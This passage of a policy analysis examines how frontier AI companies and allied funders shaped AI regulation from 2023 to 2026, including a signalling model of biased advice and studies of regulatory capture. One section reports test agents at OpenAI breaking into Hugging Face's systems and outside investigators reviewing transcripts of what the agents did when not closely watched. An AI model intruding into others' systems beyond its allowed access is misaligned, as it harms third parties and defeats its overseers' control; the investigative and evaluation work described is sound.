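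Much of this resembles Altman's Senate testimony in May, when he also proposed licensing above a capability threshold and standards written by many parties. The paper may have set out OpenAI's existing position in more detail, with outside experts' names attached. Or Altman's testimony may have drawn on work for the paper, which went through a workshop as a draft before publication. Either way, an official who asked GovAI for a second opinion on OpenAI's proposal would have been asking one of the proposal's co-authors.

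The paper also suggested that developers might need to delay openly releasing potentially dangerous frontier models until they could do so safely. This follows from the argument about how quickly models spread. It would have burdened OpenAI and Google DeepMind very little, since they already kept the weights of their best models secret.

### What officials did with it

GovAI reports that experts cited the paper in testimony to the House and the Senate, and that the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety also cites it. The Senate witness was Yoshua Bengio, who testified in July 2023 and also chaired the scientific report, so he was involved in two of the three documented uses. The House witness was Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank. These citations are good evidence that the paper reached officials, but weak evidence that any of them acted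 on it.

The term "frontier" spread faster than the paper's plan. Within three weeks of the paper's publication, the word had appeared in the White House commitments and in the name of the Frontier Model Forum, and by September it was in the name of Britain's Taskforce. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which employed six of the paper's authors, were negotiating the White House text that summer, and officials could have picked up the word from them without reading the paper. The route from the paper to the British government was more direct, because GovAI staff were working in the technology department and Leung joined the Taskforce that autumn.

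*From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, gives an idea of how small this field was. For an overview of possible requirements, it refers readers to the joint paper and to an October 2023 article for CSET by Toner and Tim Fist. Fist was also one of the joint paper's 24 authors, who thanked Toner among others.

### Fellows paid by a foundation

On October 13, 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022, with nearly $3 million set aside for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for government staff in this way.

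Horizon fellows worked for Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who organized the Insight Forums with Schumer. Young's office said its fellow specialized in biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Another fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI and worked for Senator Blumenthal, who was then promoting his licensing framework.

Politico also traced the funder's other grants and its ties to the companies. The funder gave CSET $55 million before CSET's launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. It gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. That September, Matheny joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He had once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows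 in key government offices, secured influence*.

Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Many of these people shared a philosophy, effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Some of its followers considered the risk of human extinction one of their highest priorities.

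Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, an ethics watchdog, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who had attended the first Insight Forum, feared that experts with this funding would help bring in licensing, which few companies could afford to comply with, and that this would protect OpenAI and Anthropic.

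The organizations denied it. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not select fellows for their views on long-term risk, and did not direct them to particular offices. He did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. RAND said strict rules kept funders from influencing its findings and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He also said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than small firms. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

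Stretton's description goes too far. A foundation paid these fellows, and Politico identified only one who had come from an AI company. Jack Clark's position also counts against the theory that the network was seeking licenses for Anthropic's benefit, because he had said publicly in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners." Moskovitz's pledge would stop him from profiting personally, but his foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

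The critics had a stronger case on disclosure. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the investigation for Fortune, called the influence covert. That is partly unfair to Horizon, because Politico found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website. The word better fits what the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott did in April, when he sent a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the draft wasn't final. That may be so, but by Alstott's account it had already been shared widely in Congress, and opponents of the proposal had no chance to reply.

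Even a well-informed, sincere Horizon fellow could narrow the range of advice in a Senate office. In August 2022 an Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Zwetsloot himself thought the government should have its own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it. Congress had not hired such experts, and a foundation with strong opinions was offering trained people for free.

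### Experts on present harms

Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian complained more broadly that the attention to extinction was distracting lawmakers from damage AI was already doing through bias, misinformation and violations of privacy and copyright. Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest, so the choice of subject mattered a great deal.

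These researchers worked from outside the companies and tested systems already on sale, so the companies could not easily monopolize what they learned. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found that the programs made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. Raji later worked with Buolamwini to check whether the companies had improved their products. A senator who wanted to know whether an AI product discriminated could have learned at least as much from these researchers as from Altman.

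These experts had access to officials but little say over the subjects discussed. Raji had a seat at the Insight Forum, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, was on the list for the Bletchley Park summit. In late September 2023, civil rights and consumer groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. But the White House commitments left out most of what they cared about, and the British summit was designed to focus on frontier risk. They also had less money, and Raji described the network around Open Philanthropy as "much more coordinated" than her own side.

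Despite their quarrel, both camps wanted outsiders to examine models, and neither trusted the companies to regulate themselves. Politico also quotes RAND's reply that analysts can study catastrophic and immediate risks at the same time. This is true, but it doesn't address Venkatasubramanian's worry, which was about Congress.

### Universities and company resources

University researchers, who looked like the natural independent advisers, needed resources that the companies owned. Industry released 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022 and universities released three, according to the AI Index for 2023. Anderljung and colleagues noted that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create. That was several times GovAI's entire budget.

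Their paper describes how Stanford researchers tried to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 in March 2023. The cost was so low because they started with Meta's LLaMA and trained it on answers from one of OpenAI's models. The result, Alpaca, did not match ChatGPT, and they soon took the public version offline because of its cost and safety problems. The project taught outsiders something about how easily abilities spread between models, but it relied on two companies' products.

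Dependence of this kind can affect advice even when nobody asks for a favor. Wei and colleagues call it "academic capture" when industry influences academics who then influence policymakers. Experts raised it in 10 of their 17 interviews and raised companies' control of information in nine. The interviewees described companies steering research agendas and promoting particular researchers. These accounts are informed opinion and don't measure how often this happens. Hadfield and Shavit, for instance, had ties to OpenAI while they worked on the joint paper, but they disclosed them, and the paper called for more regulation than OpenAI then faced.

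Wei and colleagues recommend giving academics access to computing power and data, creating more careers outside industry, and providing funding that doesn't come from the companies. Anderljung and colleagues also want governments to offer computing resources to academics. Public money for computing would have helped researchers build and study their own models, but it would not have given them access to GPT-5 before its release.

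### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers had better access by late 2026, after a series of incidents embarrassed the companies. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days and took no payment. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI let them question its staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Unlike tests before a release, which show what a model does for the tester, these transcripts recorded what models had done inside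 the company when nobody was watching closely. The investigators used them to correct the usual press account of the agents' motive.

OpenAI still set the study's limits. The study focused on a single week in July and left out earlier incidents during training and the company's plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. That August, The Decoder reported that METR wanted more access in future investigations, including the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

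On September 12 Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic and give them access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a testing organization would want this. Until recently outsiders often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release, but some of the worst failures could happen months earlier, while the company was using the model internally.

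Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company that it would pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine.

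METR's terms at Anthropic are much better than those it had at OpenAI in August. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. METR can't see customer data or legal advice, and it usually can't see the models' architecture, one of the details OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4.

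OpenAI's version is more limited. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised each access "based on what each evaluation needs", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge, because the assessors lack employee-level access. He seems to be right, although OpenAI calls this a first phase. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what it couldn't examine, so readers should be able to judge how much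 its findings cover.

What outside evaluators can learn from formal access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties.

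The pledges did not settle who would fund the work. Venkatasubramanian, who had criticized Open Philanthropy's funding in 2023, told CNBC that the problem, "as always, is money", because somebody has to pay for this work. Anthropic pays Accenture and has discussed pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves. The nonprofits would then take no money from the companies but would have to raise it elsewhere, which in 2023 had often meant from Open Philanthropy.

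## Why officials turned to the companies, and how much an interested adviser can teach

Officials had five plausible reasons to ask the frontier companies for advice in 2023. The companies had unpublished knowledge, they could answer quickly, they had status, no voluntary deal was possible without them, and they had few rivals as advisers. Most meetings probably involved several of these reasons, but the cases differ enough to compare their importance. Each reason also calls for a different remedy. Hiring researchers, for example, can give a government its own expertise, but it won't make senators less eager to hear from someone with Elon Musk's status.

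### Five reasons compared

Britain is the strongest evidence that officials turned to the companies for unpublished knowledge. Sunak's government hired experienced researchers who could judge for themselves much of what the companies said, yet it still had to ask for access to unreleased models. The May 2023 Senate hearing is evidence against this explanation, because senators wanted Altman's opinion on privacy law, liability and warfare even though he claimed no special knowledge of these subjects.

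Speed mattered most for company safety policies, and six companies answered Michelle Donelan's request for them within about six weeks. But the European Commission had years to consult academics on its AI law, and its senior officials still met mostly with businesses in 2023. The companies also weren't always quick, and Britain waited a long time for access to their models.

The Senate is also the clearest example of status attracting officials to the companies. Senators turned out in unusual numbers for the closed forum with Musk and Zuckerberg. Brussels is the exception, because Commission officials were already meeting OpenAI in June 2022, when few people outside the field had heard of it.

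The White House had no law to apply, so it could get commitments only from companies willing to make them. This explains the guest list for its May 4 meeting better than a shortage of expertise does, because Kamala Harris could have learned about red teaming from a professor, but she needed OpenAI itself to promise to do it. Congress can pass laws without the companies' consent, but senators still consulted Altman privately. Legislators may want to know whether a company will comply with a law, fight it or leave the market, as Altman briefly threatened to do in Europe.

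The companies had little competition as advisers on the narrow subject of frontier models. Hardly any independent experts had tested such a model before its release, and some of those who wrote about regulating them did so with company staff. Many independent experts could advise on most other subjects, and they outnumbered company representatives even at the Senate's forum on extreme risks.

Consent and status seem to be better explanations than unpublished knowledge for who got invited. The shortage of expertise that Dickinson describes is a persuasive explanation when an agency is writing a detailed rule, but less so when a senator is questioning a celebrity. Unpublished knowledge mattered more once the conversation began, because officials then had to decide how much of the advice to believe.

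### A model of biased advice

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives economists' standard model of this problem. An adviser sends a message to a decision-maker who knows less, and the decision affects them both. Sending the message doesn't itself change the adviser's payoff, and the decision-maker can't check whether it is true.

Suppose the right leniency for an AI rule is a number t between 0 (very strict) and 1 (very lenient). The company knows t, while the government knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing from the company, the government chooses a rule y. The government's loss is (y − t)², so it wants y to equal t. The company's loss is (y − t − b)², so it wants a rule more lenient than the right one by b, its bias.

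The company can't report t and be believed. If the government took every report at face value, the company would report t + b. The government would learn to subtract b, and the company would then add more. Vague messages can still be credible, because the company could only exaggerate by moving up a whole category, which may produce a rule more lenient than even the company wants.

The government can believe at most N different messages from the company, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for N = 3 and 1.2 for N = 4, so the company can send three messages, roughly "strict", "moderate" and "lenient". The first cut between them is at (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N, or 0.133. Each range is wider than the one before by 4b, or 0.2, so the second cut is at 0.467.

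The government then picks the middle of the range the company reports: 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. If t is exactly 0.133, the company's ideal rule is 0.183, halfway between the first two choices, so it doesn't mind whether it says "strict" or "moderate". If t is lower, it prefers "strict", and if t is a little higher, it prefers "moderate", so the government can believe what the company says.

Advice reduces the government's error variance (the average squared gap between the rule it chooses and the right one) from 0.083 to 0.016.

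| Company's bias b | Messages the government can believe | Error variance | Reduction from no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | None |

A government would therefore be foolish to ignore a mildly biased adviser, but it would learn nothing from a strongly biased one, because a company with a bias of 0.25 or more sends the same message whatever it knows.

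The three messages aren't equally informative. The government learns that t is below 0.133 when it hears "strict," but only that t is between 0.467 and 1 when it hears "lenient." A company that wants leniency teaches more when it admits that strict rules are necessary. This argument works only if the government knows which way the adviser leans, which makes it hard to apply to Altman, who asked the Senate for licensing. If he wanted strict rules for the reason Stigler gave, he was biased toward strictness, and his request for them was the vague message. Senators in May 2023 had no good way to tell which kind of adviser they had.

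The calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of 2023. Nobody knows what b was for OpenAI or Google, and 0.05 is an arbitrary choice. The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- A rule differs from another only in how lenient it is. Real proposals also differ in whom they cover and what they require.
- The company knows the right answer. In 2023 developers were themselves unsure what their next models would do, and Dickinson, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, doubts that legislators can ever gather the detailed, changing information that good rules require.
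- The government knows the company's bias, and the two meet only once. A company that expects to brief the same official next year has a reason to be more careful.
- Both sides settle on the most informative pattern of messages. There is always another in which the company talks nonsense and the government ignores it, so the figures in the table are best cases.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that patterns of this kind exist in the model, but they confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

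### Making the advice more informative

The company also loses when the government can't believe what it says. Under some further assumptions, Crawford and Sobel show that both sides would prefer the pattern with the most messages before the adviser learns the facts. A developer may therefore have a selfish reason to let others check its claims, though it might prefer that they didn't once it has bad news.

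The first way out is to make the information verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with an older one, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. In Milgrom's argument, applied to AI, a developer with very good safety results publishes them, because otherwise officials would take it for an average company. Officials then think less of the companies that stayed silent, so the next best developer publishes too. This continues until officials assume that any company still silent has the worst results.

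The argument works only if officials assume the worst when a company says nothing, and in 2023 they mostly didn't. OpenAI faced no obvious regulatory consequences for its silence about GPT-4. The EU has since moved closer to Milgrom's approach with the AI Act, whose presumption of systemic risk leaves the developer to argue otherwise. The Act's fines for misleading answers also make company statements easier to believe.

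Verifiable disclosure fails when officials can't tell whether a company is hiding a result or never looked for one. A developer that expects a bad result may decide not to run the test. The misuse clause that OpenAI criticized in its 2022 white paper would have created a similar incentive. A disclosure rule therefore also needs a duty to test and someone able to judge the quality of the tests.

A second adviser may also help, but only if it leans a different way from the first. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) study two advisers who both know the truth and speak in turn, each aware of the other. They find that when both lean the same way, the official does best to consult only the less biased one.

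In their example, one adviser has a bias of 1/40 and the other 1/9. Consulting only the first leaves an error variance of 0.0083. In the best outcome they find in which both advisers' messages affect the decision, it rises to 0.0247. The less biased adviser reports less precisely when the more biased one is also consulted, because each must anticipate how the other will respond. If neither knew about the other, the official could combine their reports and reduce the error variance only slightly, to 0.0081. By this reasoning, inviting four companies to the White House instead of one added little on any question where all four wanted the same answer. It could have helped on questions that divided them, such as whether to publish model weights.

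Two advisers who lean in opposite directions are much more useful. Suppose a campaign group wants stricter rules than the public interest requires, the company has its usual bias of 0.05 toward leniency, and the right answer is 0.5. The group speaks first, and the government will follow the group's advice unless the company proposes something at least 0.1 higher.

If the group honestly says 0.5, the company can accept that or object and get 0.6. The company's ideal is 0.55, so it likes both equally and may as well accept. If the group says 0.46 instead, the company can object and get 0.56, which it much prefers. That rule is more lenient than 0.5, so the group tells the truth.

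This works for every right answer below 1 − 2b, or 0.9. Above that, the company's counterproposal would have to exceed 1, the top of the scale, so the government learns only that the answer is between 0.9 and 1. The error variance falls to about 0.0001. Even a company with a bias of 0.3, which would convey nothing as the only adviser, helps reveal any answer below 0.4. The published version of the paper, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal can fully reveal the right answer.

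But both advisers need to know the answer, and in 2023 most of the companies' opponents didn't. Gary Marcus could argue with Altman in the Senate, but he didn't know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on. Civil rights groups and safety campaigners could challenge a company's reasoning but couldn't correct its account of a model they had never tested. Other developers knew much more, but on many questions they were biased in the same direction. Krishna and Morgan also find that two extremists, meaning advisers with a bias of at least half the scale, together reveal nothing.

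The third way is for the government to run its own tests. Suppose they show which fifth of the scale contains the right answer. The error variance then drops to 0.003 without any advice, well below the 0.016 the government could reach with the company's advice. A company with a bias of 0.05 can then add nothing, because its bias is a quarter of the range still in doubt.

Weaker tests would make the company's advice more valuable. If the tests show only which half of the scale contains the right answer, the error variance is 0.021, worse than from asking the company. If the government runs the tests and then asks the company, the error variance is 0.008, better than from either alone. Britain's early testing program was probably closer to this case. Its researchers could check some claims and ask sharper questions, but they still needed company briefings.

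Governments' own testing has limits. In Britain the government needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, so a company that advises the government also controls part of the check on its advice. Officials also learn more from tests about what a model can do than about what a rule would cost or whether companies would obey it. And a government can't test a model that nobody has trained yet, and Altman's licensing proposal was mainly about such models.

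### Lobbying as help for allies

All of this treats advice as an attempt to change an official's mind. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued instead, in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. A legislator has many aims and too little staff time to pursue them all. A lobbyist who supplies information, political intelligence and drafting lets that legislator do more of what both of them want.

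Several episodes in Europe fit this account. Meta's long table of replacement wording could save sympathetic national officials some drafting, and Mistral's arguments were useful to French ministers who already wanted a national champion. Organizations other than companies also do this. Open Philanthropy, for example, paid for a fellow in Richard Blumenthal's office.

Persuasion still mattered. Some members of the European Parliament who met the companies in March 2023 may already have been friendly to them, but that spring the Parliament dropped its plan to treat some systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

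In Crawford and Sobel's terms, a lobbyist who is an official's ally has a bias close to zero, so the official can believe nearly everything the lobbyist says. The danger is that officials with equally good ideas but no wealthy allies get less done. Disclosure rules and government testers do nothing about that. More staff for legislators would help, as would a public office that drafts and explains for anyone who asks. Congress gave up such an office when it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment.

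### Who brings evidence to regulators

Private briefings leave few records, but American agencies also ask for written comments and publish most of them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to see who supplies evidence about AI. They were testing a concern about "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain control of a decision by submitting more technical material than others can handle.

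The researchers report collecting 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, although one of their tables lists only 26. They included only requests that led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. They then removed comments shorter than two pages, near-copies from mass campaigns and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664. Businesses submitted 709 of these, more than any other group.

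They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the results against documents they had marked by hand. The extraction scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1 for the citations themselves. Of the 26,540 citations extracted, 54% were to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government material and 6% to legal sources. They then compared groups, controlling for comment length.

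| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organization | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. That seems right for the kind of capture they looked for, since businesses did not overwhelm the agencies with references. But the gap between businesses and everyone else may partly reflect a division of labor. Trade associations, which often speak for the same firms, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses.

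About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, but other groups did this too, and the differences between groups were not statistically reliable. Only 38 commenters made 55% of the self-citations, and ten of them were businesses. Tran and colleagues say in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their figures don't support this. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The researchers treat the preprint comparison as exploratory.

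The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine why a commenter cited a source, what the websites contained, or whether any citation affected a regulator. They also mention Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the rule's binding text.

The study is also limited as evidence of why governments relied on frontier companies, because it doesn't separate them from other businesses and it covers requests for comment from well beyond 2023. It counts citations, so it misses unpublished information, which is the most valuable thing a developer could give an agency. If OpenAI had disclosed GPT-4's training computation in a comment without a footnote, the disclosure would have added nothing to the company's total. The low figures for businesses could therefore mean that companies had little to offer, or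 that they offered a great deal and expected officials to accept it without sources.

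## Which safety ideas got through, and whether this was regulatory capture

By late 2026, some of the remedies proposed in 2023 for frontier AI had become law, and others had made no progress. Support from the companies usually helped an idea advance, but not always. Regulatory capture has to be judged case by case, because it requires both an outcome that is bad for the public and industry influence that caused it.

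### Eight ideas

In this table, "the companies" are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

| Idea | Who proposed it | Did the companies back it? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red teaming | ARC Evals, academics such as Gary Marcus, and the companies | Yes | Commitments in 2023, then EU law for the most capable models |
| Company safety policies | ARC Evals, then Anthropic and the British government | Yes | Commitments in Seoul, then law in California |
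| Compute thresholds | Company staff and outside experts in their joint paper | Partly; Altman preferred to measure capabilities | Law in the EU and California |
| Licensing | Altman and several senators | Split; OpenAI and Microsoft for, Anthropic's Jack Clark against | Neither |
| Liability | Senator Hawley, later with Blumenthal | Little sign of it; Altman thought people could already sue | No US federal law |
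| A general pause in training | The open letter of March 2023 | No | Neither, though 16 companies promised a conditional pause in Seoul |
| Limits on data use | Publishers and artists; Marcus wanted disclosure | No | EU law on copyright policies and data summaries; no US federal law |
| Worker protections | Unions and civil society groups | Little sign of it; OpenAI wanted a narrower employment category in the EU | No commitment; the EU Act treats hiring tools as high-risk |

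The companies didn't get what they wanted on licensing or data use. OpenAI, Microsoft and senators from both parties supported licensing, but Congress never enacted it. Google and Microsoft opposed a duty to disclose copyrighted training data, but the EU imposed a version of it.

Cost and convenience explain part of the pattern. A company can start red teaming next week, but licensing requires a statute, an agency, a budget and staff who can evaluate models. Officials might well have started with the same three ideas at the top of the table even if they had never met Sam Altman. Eight ideas are also too few for a success rate to mean much, and dividing them differently would change it.

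American policy adopted weaker versions of these ideas. Marcus wanted an outside body to examine a system before its wide release, and Altman wanted tests that a model had to pass. The White House commitments kept the tests but set no pass mark. California's law requires a safety policy but lets the company choose the thresholds. In both cases the developer still decides whether to release the model. Europe went further by letting the Commission order a model off the market.

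### Ideas that companies and independent experts shared

The top three ideas in the table had supporters inside and outside the companies. If Altman and Marcus both recommend testing and a government then requires it, nobody can tell from the result which of them it listened to. Safety policies are even harder to attribute, because ARC Evals had the idea, Anthropic wrote the first full version, and British officials promoted it within days.

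Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that Anthropic's policy and the White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. The researchers add that such agenda-setting isn't always harmful. The agenda also wasn't purely the companies' own, at least for safety policies.

Disputes between the companies and others are better evidence of influence, but only a few are clear. On the EU AI Act, Microsoft largely got its way on whether independent experts should check models, but Google and Microsoft lost on labeling text. The Seoul commitments left out Britain's suggestion that companies notify the government when a model reached a danger threshold.

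The companies' clearest defeats were in a binding statute that three institutions had to agree on. They did better in Seoul, where the text needed their signatures. This makes sense because they could refuse to sign, an option they didn't have with the statute. But companies could win in a statute too, as Microsoft's success over independent experts shows.

### What 17 interviews can establish

Wei and colleagues held their 40- to 60-minute interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people or groups from think tanks, advocacy organizations and a foundation, four of them in the EU or UK. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI.

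The experts named these as important ways for industry to influence AI policy in the United States:

- Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews.
- Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13.
- Academic capture came up in 10.
- Information management, meaning control over what policymakers know, came up in nine.

Seven experts were concerned about status. One described politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Only one expert mentioned companies flooding officials with information, and none thought companies were using private threats.

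Yet most of the interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. This is consistent with the high counts, because a person can believe companies have a great deal of influence without believing it has yet produced bad policy. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has happened, and say such accusations can be premature while the debate continues.

The counts measure expert opinion, not how often companies did these things. The researchers found the experts through professional lists, web searches and referrals, so the sample isn't random. They also showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most. This would have helped the experts remember the less obvious ones, but it may also have encouraged them to rate the listed mechanisms as important. The researchers excluded company employees, which made it easier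 for the others to speak freely but left out the industry's own explanation of its conduct.

The research came from a center at RAND, which was advising governments on AI. Gifts from RAND's supporters funded the project. Neither fact is a reason to dismiss the results, and the most quotable finding, that most experts saw no capture yet, is one that critics of the industry would not have chosen. But the experts were answering in early 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so they had few outcomes to judge.

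### What 100 news articles can establish

Birhane, Angius and colleagues were much more pessimistic in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), arguing that policymakers and the public should treat the capture of AI regulation as an emergency. They used earlier research and news reports to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

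The 100 articles came from two different sets. The researchers drew 25 at random from a collection that members of their group had shared in a private forum. They had deliberately built this collection from articles about regulation and efforts to shape the public narrative. The other 75 were Reuters articles from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. For these, the researchers searched for articles on AI policy, kept those with words such as "regulation", "antitrust" or "Musk" in the title, selected the relevant ones by hand, and then took a sample.

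How they chose the articles made a large difference to what they found:

| | 25 articles the group collected | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one mechanism | 100% | 85% |
| Average instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles that mention lobbying as a mechanism | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with a "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

The Reuters set is the better evidence, but it still can't show how common these mechanisms are in policymaking, because journalists write about conflicts more often than about routine meetings.

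The two researchers who labelled the articles also often disagreed. Reading each article separately, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They had at least one mechanism in common for another 44 and none for the other 35. They then discussed their disagreements and left out mechanisms they could not agree on, but a different team might still have produced quite different labels.

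Birhane and colleagues also use a broader idea of capture than the two-part test. One of their most common categories is "elusion of law", which includes breaking copyright or privacy law and interpreting it in self-serving ways. A developer that trains a model on books without permission may be breaking the law, but that doesn't mean it has changed the government's policy. The researchers reply, in effect, that unpunished violations become normal, which in practice puts the companies outside the law. That would be capture if the companies' influence were the reason nobody enforced the law, but showing this would require evidence about the regulator.

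The researchers say that they did not try to measure the extent of capture, and that their results do not show whether these mechanisms affected regulation. I do not see how a count with those limits can support the word "emergency", so that word has to be justified by the other research they cite and by their political judgment.

Wei and colleagues asked people who knew about private meetings but might misremember or exaggerate them. Birhane and colleagues used published reports, which anyone can check but which miss most private contact. Despite using different evidence, both teams found that companies put a lot of effort into influencing how people talk about regulation. That makes agenda-setting the best-supported mechanism, though neither team measured whether it changed a policy.

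### Three complaints that need different evidence

Critics who said in 2023 that the companies were capturing AI policy might have meant that the rules would be too weak, that the rules would shut out rivals, or that officials were neglecting present harms in favor of extreme risks. People often treated these complaints as one, although one could be true of a government without the others being true.

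**Weak rules** were the main worry of most experts in Wei and colleagues' interviews, and this complaint has the most support. The White House commitments had no deadlines or penalties, Britain's testers still need the companies' permission, and Congress has passed no general AI law. Some experts also pointed to industry's attempts to weaken the EU Act, for example by raising the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. But it is hard to show that the companies caused the weakness.

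Few rules that shut out rivals have been adopted, although Stigler's theory led many people to suspect AI companies of seeking them after Altman asked for licenses. No American developer needs a federal license to train a frontier model, and California's law requires a published safety framework only from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One said AI companies weren't yet trying to use regulation to protect their position, because they had yet to commercialize their products successfully. Another said regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars.

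The first of those reasons is out of date. By October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing stock market listings, which Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) says are expected to be among the largest ever, so both now have a business worth protecting. A former congressional staffer described a subtler method to Wei and colleagues, in which large companies get their existing practices written into law so that competitors must match them. California's law does something like this to other large developers, but not to start-ups.

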